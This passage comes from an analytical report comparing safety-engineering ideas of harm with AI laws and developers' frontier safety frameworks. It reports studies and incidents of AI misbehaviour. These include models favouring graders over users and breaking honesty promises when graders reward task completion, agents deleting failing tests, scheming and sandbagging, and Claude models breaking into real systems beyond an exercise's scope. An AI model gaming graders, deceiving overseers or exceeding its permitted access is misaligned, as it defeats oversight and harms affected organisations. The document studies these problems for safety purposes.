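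Of the four entries, manipulation departs most clearly from the engineering definition, because a manipulated election damages an institution and may injure nobody. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework, but a year later it listed the same four areas in the governance framework it wrote for the EU and California, apparently because of the law.

### California and New York count deaths and dollars

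California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

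California's law covers the kinds of damage in the engineering definition, but it sets a high minimum and leaves out environmental damage unless someone owns what is damaged. Economic damage counts only as damage to or loss of property, so a month without card payments might not qualify, though it could under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law also sets a number for severity but not for probability, whereas engineers calculating a safety integrity level quantify probability but not severity.

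Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", deaths from unconnected incidents are not added together. If a model's advice contributed to 10 deaths in each of 20 such incidents, the total of 200 would be four times the threshold, but none of the incidents would reach it.

The damage must also happen in one of three ways. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, much as OpenAI counts only net new harm.

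Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and an error kills 60 patients in one night. The death toll exceeds SB 53's threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and an unintended error is probably not murder or assault. The risk of such an error would therefore not count as catastrophic under SB 53, although functional safety exists to prevent exactly this kind of accident. Medical device rules and negligence law may well cover it.

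SB 53 sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents that have already happened. Developers must report a loss of control that causes even a single death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception requirement applies even if no damage occurs, so it resembles engineers' interest in near misses.

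New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that made its definition of what counts as catastrophic much the same as California's.

### The damage travelled further than the cause

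| Definition | Damage that counts | Causes that count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, TR 5469 | Injury, ill health, property, environment | Mainly failures of protective functions |
| NIST, "safe" | Life, health, property, environment | Any, under defined conditions |
| AI Act, serious incident | Health, property, environment, infrastructure, fundamental rights | Any incident or malfunction |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Public health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society | Advanced capabilities, including their misuse |
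| California, catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property | Weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, evading control |

Every row includes physical harm to people, but that alone does not show that engineering was the source. The engineering origin is certain for TR 5469, which cites IEC 61508, and well documented for NIST, which cites an ISO/IEC vocabulary. It is likely for the AI Act, which combines the same formula with the EU's older product safety law. The evidence is weakest for California. Its thresholds closely resemble those of SB 1047, an AI bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, and legislators might have chosen to measure disasters in deaths and dollars without knowing about Guide 51, since courts and insurers have counted both for centuries.

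The requirement that harm result from a malfunction remains mainly in TR 5469 and the EU's rule on safety components, which both cover machines that engineers already knew how to specify. Dropping it elsewhere is reasonable because a general-purpose model has no complete specification to fail against, and a person who uses one to make a weapon needs it to work well. The EU replaced malfunction with a wider set of causes that includes it. California replaced it with its own short list of causes, which does not include a frontier model simply making a terrible mistake.

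## What the developers' frameworks took from safety engineering and what they left

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act and California passed SB 53, so neither law can explain where the frameworks came from. A common explanation is that developers inherited their idea of risk from functional safety. This claim is partly testable because developers sometimes name their sources.

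### The sources that developers name

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic described as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. Just as laboratories must take stricter precautions with deadlier germs, Anthropic set stricter precautions for more capable models. Biosafety mainly aims to contain something dangerous, whereas functional safety is about how reliably a protective device works.

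OpenAI mostly refers to other AI companies' work. Footnotes to its Preparedness Framework say that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its five tests for choosing risks. *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, dates Meta's document to February 2025, two months before OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz traces the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta. This test does not appear to come from engineering, since the IEC's notes on hazards include slow harm to health.

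The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest to supporting the claim that the frameworks inherited the engineering definition of harm. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* says that methods from safety and security engineering have "inspired many frontier AI frameworks". The examples it gives are technical risk assessments, defined risk thresholds and tests of whether safeguards work. A company can use any of these methods without adopting the engineers' definition of harm.

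The Forum also mentions nuclear energy, finance and national security, where people treat extreme risks separately from ordinary ones. It cites Britain's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The thresholds in OpenAI's and California's documents are much closer to this definition than to Guide 51, which sets no minimum level of harm.

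NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are less likely sources for the developers' frameworks. ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. NIST's framework came earlier, and its advice to stop development when severe harm is imminent resembles Anthropic's original promise to pause, but a company could easily have thought of that itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, liken the developers' testing to a separate NIST programme for assessing AI. Both rely on benchmarks and on red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Security testers also use red teams, so the similarity is weak evidence that the developers borrowed from NIST.

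### Four possible borrowings

The table grades four apparent borrowings. "Cited" means that developers, or researchers they rely on, name an engineering source. "Structural" means that developers follow the same steps as safety engineers, for the same purpose, but don't name a source. "Merely similar" means that another origin explains the similarity at least as well as borrowing does.

| Element of the frameworks | Engineering counterpart | Evidence of borrowing |
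|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Safety cases | Cited, through research papers |
| Judging and accepting residual risk | The same | Structural |
| Threat models | Hazardous events | Merely similar |
| Capability levels | Safety integrity levels | Merely similar |

The evidence of borrowing is strongest for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Two papers from 2024, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, proposed using them for frontier AI because of their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this work in their frameworks.

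A safety case can support almost any claim about safety. Clymer and colleagues use it to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Developers could therefore borrow the form of the argument and supply their own definition of harm.

Residual risk is a less certain case of borrowing from safety engineering. When a model needs safeguards, OpenAI's staff write a report that includes an assessment of the remaining risk. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Engineers follow much the same sequence and call whoever makes the final decision the risk owner. British regulators expect the risk owner to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. OpenAI gives no comparable rule for when to stop. Banks and insurers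 also talk about residual risk, so OpenAI could have learned the sequence from them.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that a threat model is analogous to a hazardous event, because each describes how harm could come about. But the Frontier Model Forum says developers adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. Its account of the method focuses on people who want to cause harm, whereas a hazardous event can be an accident, such as a gas tank bursting.

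Feakins and colleagues also call the developers' capability levels a potential analogue of safety integrity levels. Both scales link greater danger to stricter precautions, but a capability level describes the source of danger, while an integrity level describes the protection against it. McDermid and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's levels "are not hazards or failure modes" and are closest to what engineers call particular risks, such as an aircraft engine breaking apart and severing power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

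One experiment shows how hard it would be to assign a real integrity level to a model. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a training method reduced how often models schemed, or secretly pursued their own aims, from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. A tenfold reduction is just enough for level 1, the lowest level on the IEC's scale. An engineer would probably not assign even level 1, because nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use will meet situations like those in the tests.

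### Safety cases that begin at deployment

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and alignment researchers borrowed the safety case but left out much of what makes it useful. They say most safety cases for frontier AI are made at deployment and rest on tests that found no unacceptable danger. Engineers, by contrast, start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to use because people made careful decisions throughout its development. Bird-strike tests are only one step in that process, and passing them would not be enough to show that the engine is safe.

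They sketch an alternative for two hazardous events: a model helping someone make a weapon, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer would make claims about development, deployment and the period after release, and support every claim with evidence. For weapons, the developer could start by removing dangerous material from the training data. Before training begins, it could also consider whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read, since such a model might perform better but be harder to oversee.

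They also object that one published template rests its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They point out that the argument for using safety cases in AI depends entirely on their success in other industries. If developers leave out the features that made safety cases work in the nuclear industry, that success is little evidence of how well they will work in AI.

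Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their paper to deployment decisions, but noted that others could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also discuss development, and propose a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases would hide how decisions at one stage affect another.

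Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would prefer developers to report the evidence about risk rather than write safety cases, which he thinks have bad "epistemic effects". He presumably worries that people who have to argue for a conclusion stop looking for evidence against it. Engineers call this problem "paper safety", a term that Feakins and colleagues take from the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Feakins and colleagues answer that people writing a good safety case collect evidence of risk from the beginning.

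Another remedy is for a red team to write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues reject this idea, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered it and turned it down. McDermid and colleagues had thought it "might have considerable merit". Habli co-wrote both papers, so safety engineers have evidently not settled the matter either.

Developers have since moved in both directions. In early February 2026, Anthropic still required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. Two weeks later it introduced Risk Reports, in which it quantifies the risk from all its deployed models. These seem closer to what Greenblatt wants. OpenAI's work on safety documents for training runs is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want.

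The comparison with aircraft is somewhat unfair to developers. Engineers know far more about which design choices stop an engine blade from cracking than anyone knows about which training choices stop a model from deceiving people. Evidence from early in development is weaker for a model than for an engine, so it makes sense to rely more on testing the finished product. But these tests are most convincing when they show that a model cannot do serious harm. Once a model has a dangerous ability, as Astra does in cybersecurity, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well. The claim about behaviour depends heavily on training, so the criticism becomes more serious as models improve.

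### How the frameworks compare with risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards at each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to deciding what to do about a risk. The standards include ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which use the managers' definition of risk, as well as Guide 51 and a standard for medical devices.

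They found that developers tend not to state which definition of risk they use. OpenAI refers to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft seems to rely on the same idea. If a developer had knowingly taken its definition from Guide 51, it would probably have said so.

The developers also left out most of safety engineering's numerical measures of risk. Aviation standards allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while the frameworks mostly describe abilities or scenarios without saying how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. An integrity level of 2 means at least a hundredfold reduction in risk whether the device protects a boiler or a train, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's fourth-level thresholds for weapons and for AI research represented the same amount of risk.

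Standards writers could also learn from developers. Some developers use quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability and run expensive ones only if those signs appear, a practice Guide 51 does not mention. The frameworks also cover testing by outsiders more fully than the guide does, and some of them do the same for reporting serious incidents.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a larger group with the same lead author. It reviews the literature on each stage and sorts the unsolved problems by whether experts disagree about the science, frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to apply methods that experts already accept. It warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. For safety questions it gives priority to Guide 51, because the guide's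 main purpose is to protect life and physical integrity. That priority fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which counts inequality from biased outputs among the safety risks of frontier AI. Researchers would probably not have needed to bring in Guide 51 from outside in 2026 if developers had already inherited it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely twelve frameworks follow risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers from the non-profit SaferAI derived 65 weighted criteria from that practice and scored each framework on them. A score of 0% means that a company did not mention the practice, and 100% means that it met the highest possible standard. One of two researchers, depending on the topic, assigned the initial scores, and two more checked them for consistency.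 The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
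| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The top score was lower for analysing risks, where engineers do their calculations, than for any other part of the assessment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but METR (2025) noted in a comparison of company policies that there is no agreement on what level is acceptable. The companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of danger, which a hazard analyst would normally try to do at the start.

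These scores are a limited measure of what developers took from engineering. The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and gave credit for promising a process whether or not the process was good. They did not score an aviation or nuclear company on the same criteria, so it is unclear how far the median of 18% falls below what those industries would score. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment.

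### Why the scope is narrow

The frameworks cover bioweapons but generally not a software fault that gives one patient a fatal dose. Functional safety would cover the software fault and leave bioweapons to security specialists, so the frameworks' narrow scope needs another explanation.

Fear of catastrophe is the explanation that best fits the record. Anthropic's announcement of its first policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, limits the policy to risks "where an AI model directly causes large scale devastation". These include deliberate misuse, for example by terrorists or states, and models that act against their designers' intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the wider concern to the mid-2000s, when people who worried about superintelligence began to use "AI safety" to mean protecting humanity from it. The focus on catastrophe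 continues in the current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

Some of the gaps within that scope exist because the risks are hard to measure. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves without human control, partly because it found the research methods immature. But difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why developers considered only catastrophes. The frameworks also leave out racial bias in lending models, which testers can easily check. The risks that developers did include haven't proved easy to measure either. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 announcement, quotes the company as finding its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than anticipated".

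Legal requirements came later, and lawmakers seem to have learned from developers. The same summary says that California, New York and the EU drew on principles from voluntary policies. The law now influences frameworks too. A sample framework by METR (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and only secondarily on company policies. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. The law gives companies a reason to keep the narrow scope that their frameworks already had.

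Engineering may still have helped justify the frameworks' scope. The Forum argues that extreme risks are especially suitable for engineering methods because countries generally agree about them, whereas culture may affect how people see other harms from AI. Fearnley and colleagues defend a narrow definition of harm on similar grounds. But on the Forum's account, developers had other reasons to choose these risks, so they did not inherit the choice from engineering.

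### When the cause of harm is an adversary

Developers depart most from functional safety in how much attention they give to malicious use. The Forum acknowledges that risk management in industries such as aviation focuses more on unintentional failures.

Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to show why intent matters. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a number she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise has altered the message, his result will almost certainly not match. But the checksum only protects against accidental changes. An adversary who intercepts the message can change it and calculate a new checksum to match, and Bob won't notice. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

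The same thing happens to failure rates. Suppose that a chatbot's filter misses 2 in 1,000 requests for help with a nerve agent, the same rate that the gas tank's cut-out had to achieve. The cut-out faces one surge in pressure every ten years. A determined user can reword the request 500 times, and if each attempt had an independent 0.002 chance of success, the chance of getting through at least once would be

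1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Even this calculation overstates how well the filter works. The user learns from each refusal, and a wording that works once will probably work again, including for anyone who reads it on a forum. The rate of 2 in 1,000 came from past requests, and it stops predicting future ones as soon as people start looking for the exceptions.

An adversary also makes it harder to estimate the other number in the engineer's calculation, how often the protection will be needed. A poor cut-out does not make pressure in the tank rise more often, so an engineer can estimate the rate of surges and the cut-out's failure rate separately and multiply them. Attackers, however, go where the protection is weakest. If a company's filter gets a reputation for being easy to fool, more people will try to fool it, so the number of attempts will rise along with the filter's failure rate. The Forum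 says that frontier developers rely more on expert estimates than on historical rates, and an adaptive adversary is a reason to expect that to continue.

Adding more safeguards helps less against an adversary than against accidents. Two independent filters that each miss 1 request in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000. If a company builds both filters on the same model, wording that fools one may well fool the other, and the combined rate could stay close to 1 in 100. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues raise it as an objection to using one AI system to vouch for another. It can happen by accident, but an adversary will search for wording that gets past both filters.

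McDermid and colleagues also contrast engineering targets of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours with tests in which tens of per cent of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) succeed. These figures measure different things, because an engineering target covers all the hours a system runs, whereas testers choose prompts that are likely to work. McDermid and colleagues accept that whether such results are tolerable depends on how people will use the model.

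OpenAI's testing follows the logic of security here. To estimate what an adversary could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. The aim is to find the worst case rather than the average case, which a failure rate describes. OpenAI's possible safeguards against malicious users include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use so that staff can stop an attacker before the harm grows too large, and giving access only to people it trusts. Refusals work somewhat like a cut-out, but monitoring and access control are standard security measures.

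Not all misuse is a security problem, however. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They count tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security problem, because the user has attacked its safeguards. But if someone downloads a model that has no safeguards and asks it to help make a weapon, the case fits neither definition, because the harm is intended but nobody has attacked the model.

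## Whether a misaligned goal counts as a malfunction

Misalignment is another problem that neither safety nor security engineers fully cover, because nobody has attacked the model and no part of it has broken. If a misaligned goal counts as a malfunction, functional safety already applies wherever that goal could injure someone. Otherwise, engineers need new methods, or someone else has to handle the problem.

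### The case for calling it a fault

Suppose an engineer intends the gas tank's cut-out to trip at 10 bar but writes 12 in the specification, and the tank bursts at 11. The cut-out followed the specification, but engineers would still call this a fault. They class it as systematic because every cut-out that follows the specification will fail the same way, so replacing the part won't help.

A badly chosen training objective is a similar mistake. A company that wants working software might reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. An agent that deletes the tests it can't pass has then done what the company asked for, even if the software doesn't work. Feakins and colleagues consider it well established that a misspecified goal is a hazard.

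A model can also learn the wrong goal from the right objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but which learned to run to the right instead, presumably because the coin was usually there. It also mentions a system for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. An engineer could call both behaviours faults, because the developers had a clear purpose and the system would stop serving it once the coin moved or the X-rays came from a new hospital.

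### The case against

The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model. Engineers measure a fault against a specification, and no specification sets out everything such a model should want. Developers have written something close to one, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's public constitution, which Anthropic says "shapes and defines" its models. But these documents have to cover almost any request, so they rely heavily on principles and judgment. Anyone can check whether a cut-out closed a valve at 10 bar within two seconds, but two people who have read the same constitution may disagree about whether a model was too eager to help.

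Testing is a bigger problem, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. A cut-out with the wrong setting trips at 12 bar both on the test bench and on the tank, so an engineer who knows the right pressure can find the mistake in minutes. But in one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 had to choose between a coding style that its grader preferred and one that users preferred. It treated the choice as a test and wrote what the users wanted. An examiner who saw only the code would not have learned how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

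Calling a misaligned goal a malfunction matters more for method than for law, since few legal definitions of AI risk require a malfunction. Engineers respond to systematic faults by requiring careful specification, design and checking, and they know from long experience which practices help. Nobody has comparable experience of which training practices give a model the right goals. So although it is reasonable to describe a misaligned goal as a systematic fault, doing so doesn't tell a developer how to prevent one.

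### How training can produce an unintended aim

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied what they call reward-seeking, an aim that can arise even when every part of the training process works as designed. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to seek reward by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model give the same answers and get the same scores, so the developers can't be sure which kind they have, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

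To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of the model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated a gap:

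share of answers in a given style when the grader prefers it and users don't − share in that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the model's output matches the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to describe users' preferences as conflicting with the grader's because a model with the goal of pleasing users might otherwise treat the two as the same.

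The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader more than earlier ones on average, although the strength of the trend varied.

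The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing its task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other's described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
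|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

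The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy that somebody else had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the copy. Learning to cheat in one setting seems to have made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in others.

These results come from unfinished versions of o3, mostly on coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. Reward-seeking does no damage while a grader is present and judges correctly. It becomes dangerous when nobody is grading or when the grader approves work that only looks correct.

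An engineer could still say that the fault lay in the training process, which rewarded the right behaviour without checking the reason for it. But the usual repair may not work, because if developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this particular grader marks down lies. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

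Reading a model's reasoning helps, but it doesn't catch everything. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without such reasoning.

### Whether it takes billions of dollars to make a hazard

Feakins and colleagues point out an inconsistency in safety cases for frontier AI, many of which consider only catastrophes. They ask whether a misspecified goal, if it is a hazard, becomes a hazardous event only when it could do billions of dollars of damage, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides this.

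Guide 51 sets no minimum amount of harm for a hazard, so a small gas canister is a hazard just as a large tank is. Severity affects how much risk the hazard poses, and so how much an engineer should spend on controlling it. In engineering terms, a harm threshold of billions of dollars is therefore a rule about which hazards to deal with first.

The rule is defensible because no company could hold up a release for every badly specified goal. But it suits misalignment less well than it suits gas tanks, because one goal can cause harm on very different scales. Suppose a model has learned to win the approval of whoever checks its work. It might delete a failed test as a coding agent, leave an awkward result out of a summary in a hospital, or hide a flaw in the safety tests for the next model at an AI company. A developer who investigates only the third case will ignore the evidence about it that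 is easiest to gather, which comes from the first two. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, training in one kind of cheating strengthened a more general tendency, which suggests that such evidence is worth having.

The engineers' formula also fails at the other extreme. Feakins and colleagues observe that human extinction would seem to have infinite severity, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite and rule out every release. They would instead use the British test of grossly disproportionate effort. The top-level claim in their sample safety case, which covers deceptive models and weapons, is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, so the argument does not cover the smaller harms they ask about.

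### How the frameworks treat misalignment

All three leading developers avoid having to decide whether a misaligned goal is a fault. Under their frameworks, they mainly assess what a model could do if its goals were misaligned, much as an engineer calls compressed gas a hazard whether or not anything has gone wrong.

| Developer | Where misalignment appears | What triggers extra measures |
|---|---|---|
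| OpenAI | In the safeguards for tracked capabilities, and in some Research Categories | High cyber capability, for large-scale use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind | In one category with AI research | Enough stealth and situational awareness to threaten human control; stricter measures once a model accelerates or automates AI research |
| Anthropic | In a threshold of its own | Heavy reliance on a model that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a global catastrophe |

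OpenAI does not track misalignment as a category, but its 2025 framework requires safeguards against it before the company uses a model with High cyber capability at large scale internally. OpenAI reasons that such a model, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company uses to control every other risk. High capability in AI research triggers only security controls, even though OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that is as useful to each of the company's researchers as a research engineer would be.

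Some of OpenAI's Research Categories add conditions. If a model can carry out a long attack without human direction and has High capability in any tracked area, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards. If testers find that a model tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for releasing it must hold despite that tendency. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI either draws out its real ability or assumes a cautious upper limit for it.

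OpenAI lists five claims that could show the safeguards are adequate: the model lacks the ability to act alone, it applies human values consistently, it follows instructions that rule out severe harm, human and AI overseers catch harmful actions, or the system gives the model no means of carrying them out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objects that the company seems willing to accept behavioural tests as proof of good values, even though a scheming model could misbehave too rarely for any test to catch it.

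The arithmetic supports him. If a model misbehaves on one task in a million and testers try 10,000 tasks, the chance that they see it happen even once is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

Over 100 million tasks after release, the model would misbehave about 100 times. Engineers have the same trouble with rare failures, but a model, unlike a valve, may behave better when it is being watched. This makes the last two of OpenAI's claims stronger, because they can hold regardless of the model's goals.

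Google DeepMind treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area until April 2026, when it merged it with AI research. The lower level of the merged category covers models that can discover details of their own deployment and get around basic oversight, so that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from its own staff's use of the model. It can accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough or if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. The upper levels depend entirely on how much the model speeds up or automates AI research. A deceptive model that was poor at AI research would therefore reach only the lower level, for which the company does not require a safety case.

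Anthropic's threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that their systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, and how it monitors them, in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee it.

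### Misalignment that stays out

A model can be misaligned without coming near any of these thresholds. The most common example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) used the word "sabotage" to separate its subject from misalignment in general, and excluded sycophancy and test-hardcoding. Test-hardcoding means writing a program that produces the answers a test expects without solving the problem. It is a form of cheating on tests, which made gpt-oss-120b more of a reward-seeker. A company that leaves test-hardcoding out of a risk report may therefore miss an early sign of the sabotage the report covers.

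Feakins and colleagues note that sycophancy could amplify bias or cause some kinds of psychological harm, and they give an example of how a safeguard can make sycophancy worse. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from giving dangerous information. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the same training can make the model more sycophantic. A risk owner might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but if sycophancy is out of scope, nobody has to record the decision.

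Developers study misalignment below the catastrophic level. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes cases in which an AI agent altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. It hopes developers can measure such failures and build safeguards against them. None of this work sets a level at which a developer would have to delay a release.

### Misaligned models on real systems

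Several incidents in 2026 combined an ordinary fault with behaviour that the fault did not fully explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required breaking into a simulated network. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

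An engineer would start with the misconfiguration, which has an obvious fix. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to give stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a higher chance of doing real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a case with no such misconfiguration, because Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

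Anthropic called the models' actions in the four earlier incidents misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence. On this account, they had the goal the testers gave them but lacked a limit the testers took for granted. This resembles an incomplete specification, so these incidents fit the engineers' idea of a systematic fault better than a model with a secret aim would.

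Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases of similar severity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Much like a cut-out fitted to a tank, the classifier adds a specified protective function that engineers can test, and it leaves the model's aims unchanged.

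### A false tip to the police

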